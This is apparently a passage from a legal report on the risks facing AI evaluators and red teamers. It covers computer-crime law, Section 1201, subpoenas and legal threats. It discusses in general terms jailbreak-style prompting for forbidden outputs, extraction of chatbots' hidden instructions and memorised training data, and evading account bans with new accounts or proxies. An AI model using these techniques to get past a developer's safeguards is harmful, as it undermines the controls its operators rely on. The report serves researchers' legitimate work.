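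Under Kerr's test, people can most easily tell what conduct could send them to prison. The trespass approach is closer to how judges have treated people who ignore a personal order to leave, and evaluators are at greatest legal risk in that situation.

### Research that breaks a website's rules

A year before *Van Buren*, a judge considered a plan much like an AI bias test. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited false information. With other researchers and a media company, they sued the government, arguing that the First Amendment protected their research from prosecution.

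In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to test job sites for discrimination using fake accounts, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. Judge John Bates of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. avoided the constitutional question by holding that the plan would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He reasoned that terms of service give poor notice of what is criminal because they are long, few people read them and companies can change them at will. He was also unwilling to let each website define its own crimes. Requiring a username and password made no difference if anyone could sign up for them. The ruling is the best precedent for an evaluator who uses invented users to test a chatbot, but it comes from one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts.

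In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the company hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn sent it a letter citing the CFAA and telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. It reasoned that visiting a page open to the whole internet probably isn't access "without authorization." Some chatbots answer anyone without requiring an account, and an evaluator testing one of those could rely on *hiQ*. But most evaluators have to log in, and the court distinguished LinkedIn's public pages from sites that require a password.

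An evaluator who defeats a hacking claim can still lose on the contract. In November 2022, the trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

### Prompting for a forbidden output

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether getting a chatbot to give a forbidden answer violates the CFAA. The argument that it does is weak under *Van Buren*, because the user sends a message through the interface the developer provided and the model generates an answer in response. Getting past a refusal does not give the user access to a stored file that was off limits.

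A developer might also invoke the CFAA's ban on sending a command that intentionally causes damage to a computer. Damage includes any impairment to the "integrity" of a program or system. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Ryan Calo and colleagues, asked whether deliberately fooling a machine-learning system could qualify, and found that the statute gave no clear answer. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), co-written by the security expert Bruce Schneier, concluded that much of this research would be lawful if the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly, as it did in 2021. A prompt that produces one bad answer in one conversation does not change the model for other users, so it is hard to see what the evaluator has damaged.

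Developers have used the word "hack" for prompting. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission, and attached about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its text. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms. The Times replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

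The hacking accusation had little legal effect. OpenAI made it in a motion to dismiss some of the newspaper's claims, and the motion contained no CFAA claim. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead without deciding whether any hacking had occurred. The Times also had no prospect of suing for defamation, because statements in court filings are generally immune from such claims. An evaluator whose work becomes evidence in a lawsuit can expect similar language, which would be an allegation rather than a ruling.

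### Extracting hidden instructions or training data

Many chatbots start each conversation with instructions from the developer that users can't see. A developer has a better CFAA argument against someone who extracts these instructions, because they existed before the user asked and the developer meant to keep them private. It could compare them to the off-limits files in *Van Buren*. The evaluator could reply that it never opened a file, and only asked a question that a model with access to the text answered by repeating it. Similarly, if a receptionist reads a confidential company memo to a caller, the fault is the receptionist's, because the caller has not broken in.

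OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, used this theory in a February 2025 lawsuit against a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway used someone else's professional credentials to gain access and then extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions. Its claims included violations of the CFAA, Section 1201 and trade secret law. No court appears to have ruled on the hacking question in that case. A rival that wants to copy a product is also a much less sympathetic defendant than a nonprofit that wants to know whether a chatbot has hidden instructions to recommend a sponsor's drugs.

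Training data is less like an off-limits file, because a model memorizes some of it but doesn't store it as a database that anyone could open. In November 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities reported that they had extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages from ChatGPT for about $200. They had told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI did not sue them. Advance notice doesn't authorize the extraction, but it makes the research look much less like theft to a judge or prosecutor.

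### Using another person's login

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to borrow an account. A colleague may have access to an unreleased model, or a volunteer may offer an account with years of history so the evaluator can see how the model responds to a long-term user.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Nosal* (2016) should discourage evaluators from using someone else's login after a developer has revoked their access. David Nosal left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry to start a competitor, and the firm ended his access to its computers. People working with him then searched the firm's database using the login of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to share it. The court upheld his conviction by two votes to one, because only the firm could give permission and it had withdrawn Nosal's. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting, worried that the reasoning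 could reach ordinary people who share passwords with their families.

The majority in *Nosal* stressed that Korn/Ferry had specifically revoked Nosal's access, so using a volunteer's login may be less risky if the developer has never excluded the evaluator. But an evaluator gains little by relying on that distinction, because it can ask the volunteer to type in the prompts and send back the answers. This avoids the password problem, though the volunteer then takes on any risk of breaking the terms. If the account holder works for the developer and the model is unreleased, borrowing the login is much closer to what Nosal's colleagues did.

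### Opening a new account after a ban

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the case that should worry uninvited evaluators most. Power Ventures ran a website that let people see all their social media accounts in one place. In December 2008, with its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

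Judge Susan Graber held that Power had not violated the CFAA at first, because it could reasonably have thought that its users' permission was enough. Breaking Facebook's terms of use would not by itself have made Power liable either. But once Facebook's letter arrived, Power knew it no longer had permission, and its continued access was without authorization. Graber compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out even though the friend gave him permission to open the box. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent investigating and responding. The trial court later awarded Facebook $79,640.50.

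The more personal and explicit a ban from an AI service is, the more an evaluator's position resembles Power's. A letter telling a named researcher "you may not access our services for any purpose" is a clearer order not to return than an automatic email that reads "your account has been closed for violating our usage policy". Graber also wrote that getting around a blocked internet address would not be enough by itself to make access unauthorised, since a blocked user may not realise that anyone has banned them.

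An evaluator could argue that *Van Buren* has weakened *Power Ventures*. If the sign-up page still accepts anyone with a credit card, the technological gate is open and only the developer's letter forbids access. Barrett's footnote left open whether such a ban is enough. The Ninth Circuit decided *hiQ* after *Van Buren* and treated *Power Ventures* as good law for sites that require a login, so an evaluator in California should assume that a clear written ban ends its permission. It can ask the developer to reinstate its access, use a model with downloadable weights, or have an independent group that has received no ban repeat the test. It should not arrange that group's access itself, because Graber warned that enlisting a third party would not excuse someone whose permission had ended.

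### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

The Justice Department's May 2022 policy against CFAA charges for good-faith security research covers only people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and who do so in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet is not acting in good faith, even if they call it security research.

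The policy is guidance for the department's own lawyers. A developer can still sue after a prosecutor declines to charge, and state prosecutors can ignore the policy.

The policy probably does not cover most AI evaluation. Testing whether a model's safeguards can keep people from getting weapon recipes is fairly easy to describe as testing for a security flaw, but testing whether a model gives worse career advice to women is not, since no one has to defeat any security to get the advice. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security researchers, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI systems but did not get the clarity it wanted.

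Another part of the same policy may help bias researchers more. The department said that breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is what the researchers in *Sandvig* had planned. An evaluator who invents a user to test a chatbot for racist answers is doing something very similar. But the policy still lets prosecutors charge someone who ignores a clear written order to stay off, so it offers little protection to a banned evaluator whose research isn't about security.

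### State law, Britain and the European Union

Every American state has its own computer crime law, and some are easier for a developer to use than the CFAA. California's law lets a computer system's owner sue without showing a $5,000 loss, and a court can order a losing defendant to pay the owner's legal fees. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under that law as well.

The Texas statute is a particular problem for evaluators because it makes consent ineffective when it is used for a purpose other than the one the owner gave it for. That is close to the reading of federal law that the Supreme Court rejected in *Van Buren*. A companion statute lets victims recover their legal fees. These provisions matter most to people who test xAI's models, since xAI's terms require disputes to be brought in Texas.

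The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence requires no minimum loss, and there is no defence for research in the public interest. In a 1999 extradition case about an American Express employee who looked at customer accounts she had not been assigned, the House of Lords held that permission to see some data does not cover other data of the same kind. A British prosecutor could use that reasoning against someone who extracts a chatbot's hidden instructions. It would help much less against someone who asks a forbidden question, because the developer has agreed to let customers ask questions.

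The Act gives companies no claim for damages, so a developer would have to report the evaluator to the police or sue for breach of contract. British security researchers have complained for years that the Act makes ordinary testing risky, and the government began reviewing it in 2021. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, then security minister, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. A defence limited to vulnerabilities would leave the legality of tests for bias or harmful speech uncertain, as the American policy does.

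EU law is clearer about terms of service. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish illegal access only if the person infringed a security measure. Its recitals state that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. Whether a model's refusal is a "security measure" is still open to argument.

### Whether a model's safeguards are copyright locks

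Congress enacted Section 1201 in response to fears that people would crack the encryption on films and music. The section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work. A DVD's encryption is an example, because the film can't be watched without the key.

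Section 1201 would appeal to a developer because the developer doesn't have to prove any loss. It can ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the court can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that the plaintiff doesn't have to show copyright infringement either, so an evaluator sued in that circuit can't defend itself by saying that it copied nothing.

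The developer still has to identify the copyrighted work behind the lock. The model's software may be copyrighted, but an evaluator who gets a forbidden answer doesn't see the software. The answer didn't exist until the model produced it, and it may not be copyrighted, because American courts require a human author. A refusal also doesn't control access to the model, because the customer is already using it. In 2004, in a printer dispute between Lexmark and Static Control, a federal appeals court held that a lock on one way into a program doesn't control access if the owner has left another way open.

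The developer's best reply comes from *MDY*. The Ninth Circuit treated the live experience of playing Blizzard's game as a protected work, separate from the files on a player's disc, and held that the game's anti-cheating software controlled access to it. A developer could describe a conversation with its chatbot in the same way. But the analogy is weaker where a red teamer got the chatbot to produce a poison recipe, because nobody at the AI company wrote that recipe, whereas people at Blizzard wrote and drew the game's world.

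Hidden instructions are a harder case for the evaluator because people usually write them, they may be long enough to qualify for copyright, and the developer has tried to keep users from reading them. But telling a model not to reveal them is very different from encrypting them, and a court might not accept that it "effectively controls" access to them.

Other companies have tried to extend Section 1201 beyond encryption. Google sued SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results and sells access to them, for bypassing Google's defences against automated copying. The technology news site Techdirt reports that a judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to file a revised complaint.

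### The 2024 petition for an AI research exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Applicants have to show that the ban is hurting, or probably will hurt, their ability to use copyrighted works without infringing copyright. But as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains, the Librarian has no power to exempt people from the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools. An evaluator who published a program for defeating a lock could therefore be liable even if using the program was exempt.

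An exemption for good-faith security research already exists, but it applies only if the researcher lawfully acquired the device or has permission from the system's owner or operator. An uninvited evaluator testing a chatbot on the developer's servers normally meets neither condition.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss, of the company Chinnu, petitioned for a new exemption that would cover AI. During the proceeding, the petition became a proposal to protect "trustworthiness" research, which tests for harmful or undesirable outputs such as biased answers, sexually explicit material and copies of protected works. Its supporters included HackerOne; the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that lobbies for security researchers; academics, including several behind the safe harbor proposal; Senator Mark Warner; and the Justice Department's computer crime section. The section's support is a sign that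 federal prosecutors saw value in AI research beyond security, but the section did not extend the 2022 policy to that research.

Opponents called the proposal far too broad and warned that it could cover products such as Blu-ray players, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). They also said supporters had not explained which locks researchers needed to break. That criticism was fair, since most of the supporters' problems came from closed accounts and forbidden prompts, not encryption.

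The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported the researchers. It thought Section 1201 didn't apply to most of what they wanted to do, but that certain prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed academics who said the law was discouraging their work. It recommended an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but without the requirement to own the device or have the operator's permission.

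The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important and suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to protect it. She had narrowed the proposal to generative AI that companies provide online as a service, so her reasoning did not cover locks on downloaded models. She found that the companies' control of their own platforms, not Section 1201, caused the researchers' difficulties. An exemption would not stop a developer from closing an account. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Copyright Office's general counsel told reporters that disagreeing with NTIA was "not necessarily new".

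Supporters found some good news in the refusal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads the Register's full recommendation as saying that neither using prompts to get past a model's safeguards nor opening a new account after a ban violates Section 1201 by itself. Courts may find the Office's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and the Office was interpreting only Section 1201. An evaluator who relies on that reasoning to open a second account could still be in the position of Power Ventures under the CFAA. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* notes that banned researchers sometimes have to create new accounts or use proxy servers to continue their work, which is the conduct most likely to lead to a hacking claim. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, was therefore too optimistic when he told Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states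 common AI research does not violate DMCA*, that good-faith researchers could now use the techniques in the recommendation without fear.

### The rulemaking that ends in 2027

The next round of exemptions will apply from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due by August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Copyright Office announced which existing exemptions it intends to renew and which new ones it will consider. It grouped the new proposals into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six, of which two concern video games and the others concern captioning, disc playback, smart TVs and repair. None of the six covers AI research. Gayed does not name the other four, so anyone who needs an AI exemption would need to check the notice for them.

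The Office plans to renew the exemption for good-faith security research unchanged, so it will probably still require a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission. The Office also confirmed that academics at nonprofit institutions who qualify for a text and data mining exemption may break copyright locks to assemble training data for AI models.

The remaining dates come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), except for the hearings, which Gayed reports.

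| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | Supporters of new exemptions submit their arguments and evidence |
| February 22, 2027 | Opponents respond |
| March 22, 2027 | Supporters reply |
| Spring 2027 | Public hearings |
| October 2027 | New and renewed exemptions take effect |

An evaluator can't add a new proposal at this stage. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, the next chance to request an exemption through this process will be the following round, which covers the period beginning in October 2030.

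### The nonprofit's two accounts

The nonprofit in the example report used two accounts, which carry very different legal risks. It opened the first honestly and paid for it. Sending forbidden requests through that account broke the usage policy, but under *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* it was probably not hacking.

The developer's best CFAA claim is based on the second account. A court would look at what the developer told the nonprofit when it closed the first account. If the developer sent only an automatic notice, the nonprofit can argue that nobody had told it to stay away and that the sign-up page let it register again. If the developer's lawyers had written to the nonprofit's director forbidding any further use, the case would look much more like *Power Ventures*. Registering under a false name would suggest that the nonprofit knew it was unwelcome.

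The developer would then need $5,000 of loss from the second account alone. It spent about $8,000 on two engineers who studied how the nonprofit got its answers. If they spent half their time on answers from the first account, when the nonprofit still had permission, only $4,000 counts and the claim fails. If the developer had spent another $1,000 finding and closing the second account, it would just reach the threshold, as long as the court accepts investigation costs without any damage to the developer's computers. The $20 million contract doesn't count, because the nonprofit never interrupted the service.

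The nonprofit's second account is a more realistic legal danger than Section 1201, though the potential damages under Section 1201 look more frightening. If a court treated each of the 310 compliant answers as a separate act of circumvention, statutory damages would be between $62,000 and $775,000, and the developer would not have to prove any loss. But it would first have to persuade the court that a refusal is a lock on a copyrighted work, contrary to the Copyright Office's apparent view. The nonprofit could have avoided the danger from the second account by stopping when the developer closed the first. If it had finished 600 of its 1,000 requests by then, it could have published the compliance rate for those 600 and explained why the test ended early.

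## Subpoenas, legal threats and the cost of defence

An evaluator with a good defence to every claim described so far can still run out of money before a judge hears it. A developer can also subpoena an evaluator's files as part of a lawsuit against somebody else. In 2025 OpenAI sent such subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

### Demand letters and preservation notices

A dispute often starts with a demand letter, in which the developer's lawyers tell the evaluator to correct a report, take it down or stop testing. The letter has no legal force, and the evaluator doesn't have to answer. The evaluator should still read it carefully, because repeating a claim after ignoring a specific correction can be evidence of actual malice.

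The closest example to AI evaluation involves driving software. In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group led by the software executive Dan O'Dowd, released footage of Teslas hitting child-sized dummies, apparently while using Full Self-Driving. Two days later O'Dowd received Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022), which called the material defamatory and demanded documents and a public retraction within 24 hours. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla complained that the tests misrepresented its technology and disregarded testing by independent agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla demands takedown of videos of cars mowing down child mannequins* reported that Tesla also suggested the testers had not switched the software on properly and might have manipulated the footage.

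O'Dowd publicly dismissed the letter, and the Dawn Project attacked the software again in a Super Bowl advertisement the following February. Tesla appears not to have sued. But O'Dowd runs a software company and could afford lawyers, and a doctoral student who got the same letter might well have taken the video down.

Some complaints are genuine attempts to fix a mistake. In December 2025 Koi Security published a report that linked websites belonging to MeetingTV, a videoconferencing startup, to a Chinese hacking operation. According to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026), MeetingTV asked Koi to update the report and contact other security companies, and sued in March 2026, alleging that the link was an AI hallucination. Evaluators who use one model to grade another's answers could face the same accusation, and checking a sample by hand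 before publishing is much cheaper than defending a lawsuit.

A demand letter often includes a preservation notice, an instruction to keep every relevant record. In American law the duty to keep records begins when someone reasonably expects a lawsuit, so a letter threatening one will usually trigger it. The evaluator then has to switch off automatic deletion in its email and chat, keep its prompts, logs, grading notes and drafts, and tell staff and volunteers to do the same on their own phones. If it carelessly loses messages, a federal judge can order steps to make up for the loss. If it destroyed them to keep them from the developer, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable, or decide the case against the evaluator.

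### Subpoenas to people outside the lawsuit

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. In a US federal case, a lawyer for either side can issue one without a judge's approval, even to people who are not part of the case. If a family sues a developer over a chatbot's medical advice and cites an evaluator's report, the developer could subpoena the evaluator's logs and drafts, even if it has no complaint against the evaluator.

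A person or organization that ignores a subpoena risks punishment for contempt of court. But a recipient can object in writing to a demand for documents, usually within 14 days, and then withhold the disputed documents unless the other side persuades a judge to order their release. Objecting costs far less than fighting a lawsuit, though the recipient still has to search for whatever it agrees to provide. If a nonprofit has 20,000 messages that mention the developer and an employee can check 100 an hour, the search will take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

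A recipient can also ask a judge to cancel the subpoena. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI, did this when plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted to question him under oath. In *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), his lawyers argued that he was not a party to the case, knew nothing that others didn't, and would suffer an undue burden. They also objected that the plaintiffs had not tried to get the information from OpenAI first. Evaluators will find some of these arguments harder to make, because nobody else has their unpublished logs and drafts.

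Researchers have some protection against subpoenas. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), Microsoft subpoenaed two business professors for notes and recordings of interviews they had conducted with employees of its rival Netscape for a book. The First Circuit refused to order the professors to hand them over. It reasoned that academics who gather information to publish need protection much as journalists do, and that Microsoft could question the Netscape employees itself. An evaluator could use this ruling to protect a confidential source inside a developer, but would have more difficulty withholding test logs, because a developer that doubts a published finding has a good reason to ask for them.

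### What OpenAI demanded from its critics

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of harassment and a sham offer to buy it, and in August 2025 a federal judge let those claims go ahead, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). OpenAI then had a reason to look for evidence that Musk was behind other attacks on it.

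NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. They included Encode, a three-person policy group, and The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, Tyler Johnston. The Midas Project had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. The dispute was over OpenAI's corporate structure, not tests of its models, but an evaluator could receive the same kind of demand.

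Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces all nine requests to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. Most concerned Musk, Meta or the bid for OpenAI, but three did not depend on any link to Musk. In those three, OpenAI asked for a list of all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, every document about OpenAI's governance, and every document about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Encode supported the bill, which the legislature was still debating. The subpoena to The Midas Project also covered funders and governance but did not mention the bill.

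OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine way to find out who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon added that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder.

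OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, but that doesn't explain the breadth of its requests. According to Michael Page, a former litigator who worked at OpenAI and later helped some of the subpoenaed groups, Encode's brief disclosed its funders, and several of the other groups had filed no brief. Johnston said in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) that The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, which OpenAI could have checked in the group's tax filing. The San Francisco Foundation, which was also subpoenaed, had already told OpenAI's representatives that it had no relationship with Musk.

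Answering the request in full would have exposed people who had nothing to do with Musk. The Midas Project's report drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston thought the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Evaluators who rely on sources inside a developer would also risk exposing them.

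A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home during dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often do this work part-time and that this one had phoned ahead. Encode objected and refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded to the objection. Kwon says that the lawyers on both sides were civil, that Encode denied having some of the material and withheld the rest, and that the period for gathering evidence then closed.

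No judge appears to have ruled on the nonprofits' own subpoenas, but Field reports that the court had become uneasy about how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in late August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked, at least temporarily, further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any role Meta had played in it. Meta had objected to a subpoena, arguing that OpenAI should ask the people who had actually joined the bid (Fortune, 2025). Unlike Meta, which has a legal department, Encode depended on lawyers who worked for free.

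The nonprofits also had constitutional arguments. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights group to reveal its members. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied the same principle to a political campaign's internal messages sought in a lawsuit. Anyone seeking such private information must show that it is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. An evaluator can use this rule to protect its donors from a developer that is only curious. The rule would help much less if the developer had evidence that a rival had paid for a rigged test, because the funding would then be directly relevant to malice.

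Calvin estimated that free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. OpenAI had not sued The Midas Project or accused it of making a false statement.

### The record up to December 2026

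As of December 6, 2026, no AI developer appears to have sued an evaluator over published test results. This is based on only two searches that day. Some disputes would also be very hard to find, because arbitration is usually private and an evaluator who gives in to a legal threat may never mention it.

Some critics of AI companies and their products have faced lawsuits. Proctorio, which sells software that monitors students during online exams, sued the Canadian education technologist Ian Linkletter in 2020 after he shared links to its training videos on Twitter. X, which has had the same owner as the AI developer xAI since March 2025, has continued its cases against CCDH and Media Matters. Both groups had reported on X's social network rather than on an AI model.

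Other companies have sued over research on their products. Global Plasma Solutions, which makes air-purifying technology, is seeking $1 billion from the publisher Elsevier for defamation. It alleges that Elsevier published a manipulated study despite peer reviewers' objections. The case has a trial date, and the judge has already imposed a $10,000 sanction on Elsevier, according to Retraction Watch's *Defamation suit demanding Elsevier retract paper heads closer to trial* (2026). The rulings that protected other scientific authors therefore don't guarantee that every case will end quickly.

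AI developers have a good reason to hesitate before suing an evaluator for saying that their safety figure is false, because the evaluator can then demand the internal tests behind the figure and question the people who ran them. A developer that has published only its best results may not want to release the others. Developers can close the evaluator's account without exposing themselves to these demands.

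### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with the Ad Observatory, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy's project at New York University, shows how far a company can go without suing. The project's browser extension copied the advertisements Facebook showed volunteers and information about why they had seen each one. The researchers used the data to find political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label.

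In October 2020, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Facebook sent the researchers a letter telling them to shut the project down and delete their data by November 30. They refused. When Facebook disabled their accounts the following August, they also lost access to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that they and others were using to study misinformation.

Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. It had reason to worry, because an outside researcher's app had earlier gathered data about users' friends and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The New York researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names already appeared on public advertisements. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information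 about friends. The FTC also disputed that its order required the ban, so the privacy argument looks weak in this case.

AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, gave up at about the same stage. About 1,500 volunteers were helping it study how Instagram ranks posts. In May 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and mentioned a "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took that as a threat to sue and ended the project in July. Facebook denied that it had meant to sue.

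### Pressure from the US government

Some groups that test AI models have faced government demands over other work. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and tests how often chatbots repeat false claims. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from it for an inquiry into whether advertisers had colluded to boycott certain publishers. The agency also approved a merger of two advertising companies on the condition that they not direct spending according to publishers' political views. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that this was punishment for its ratings.

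In August 2025 CCDH reported that more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT answers to researchers posing as 13-year-olds were harmful. That December the State Department tried to bar CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the United States, where he is a permanent resident. The department accused him of pressing American platforms to censor opinions, so its complaint was about social media, not the ChatGPT test. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

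The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate for speech, which gives evaluators a defence against the government that they don't have against a company. Media Matters used this defence when the FTC demanded its records. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on X.

### Whether researchers are holding back

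A chilling effect on AI evaluation is plausible but poorly measured. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers run milder tests and keep findings private, and that many wait to see what happens to the first people who try a method, then copy them closely. One suspension could therefore discourage many people who never receive a legal threat. But these reports come from informal discussions, so they don't show how many studies were never done.

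In security research, a neighbouring field, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a survey of 414 researchers in 2016. Sixty percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The question was only about reporting flaws to companies, so some of these researchers may have kept looking for flaws but stopped telling the companies. A developer that threatens evaluators might likewise learn about problems only when the press reports them.

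Fear of legal action may not explain all of the 100 or more disrupted studies of X, because X had also started charging high prices for data. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of AI evaluators. A useful survey would include people who left the field and cover specific abandoned tests rather than general anxiety.

Some recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas have still challenged the company publicly. Calvin published his account in October 2025. Another recipient, Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, is one of the lawyers behind Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against OpenAI and four other developers. However, these are professional advocates, some of them lawyers, who are less likely than most people to give up. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that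 the subpoenas were among the things that unsettled leaders of other nonprofits and foundations about OpenAI. If some of those leaders have since decided not to fund a critical report, the public is unlikely to hear of it.

### Insurance, defence funds and free legal help

Defending a full lawsuit can cost far more than answering a subpoena. When Francesca Gino sued the Data Colada bloggers, supporters raising money for their defence estimated that it would cost between $50,000 and $600,000, depending on how far the case went. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees over 20 months while fighting X in several places.

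Media liability insurance pays for lawyers and damages when someone sues over a publication. An evaluator has to buy it early, because most policies exclude disputes the evaluator already knows about and cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Policies commonly cover defamation and trade libel but not breach of contract or deliberate lawbreaking, so a red teamer may have no cover for the testing itself. An evaluator should check whether a policy pays for answering subpoenas and how large the deductible is. Some policies let the insurer limit its payment if the evaluator rejects a settlement, which could put heavy pressure on the evaluator to retract an accurate finding.

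University researchers can ask their employer's lawyers for help, but those lawyers represent the university. Data Colada's supporters wrote that the universities had offered to pay only part of the bloggers' legal fees. A university may also decide that a project is no longer worth the expense. The newsletter Platformer reported in 2024 that lawsuits and congressional inquiries over the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms, had cost Stanford millions of dollars. Most of the group's staff left, though Stanford denied that it was closing it.

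Defence funds can help people without an institution behind them. The appeal for Data Colada raised more than $300,000, but the researchers it supported were well known and their case attracted national attention. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, founded in 2023, supports people who face legal threats over good-faith security research. It might help someone who broke through a model's safeguards, but someone who tested a model for biased career advice would fit its purpose less clearly.

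Law school clinics and public interest groups sometimes take cases for free. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University represented the Ad Observatory researchers. Evaluators should contact such groups before they publish, when a lawyer can still change a risky sentence or warn them against opening another account. Finding a lawyer after a subpoena arrives may take up much of the 14 days allowed for objecting.

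### If the nonprofit receives a demand letter

If the developer in the example report gives the nonprofit a week to withdraw its findings and apologise, the nonprofit should first save all its records, including those from the second account. Deleting them could turn a defensible case into a very bad one, and it would not hide the account, because the developer has its own logs.

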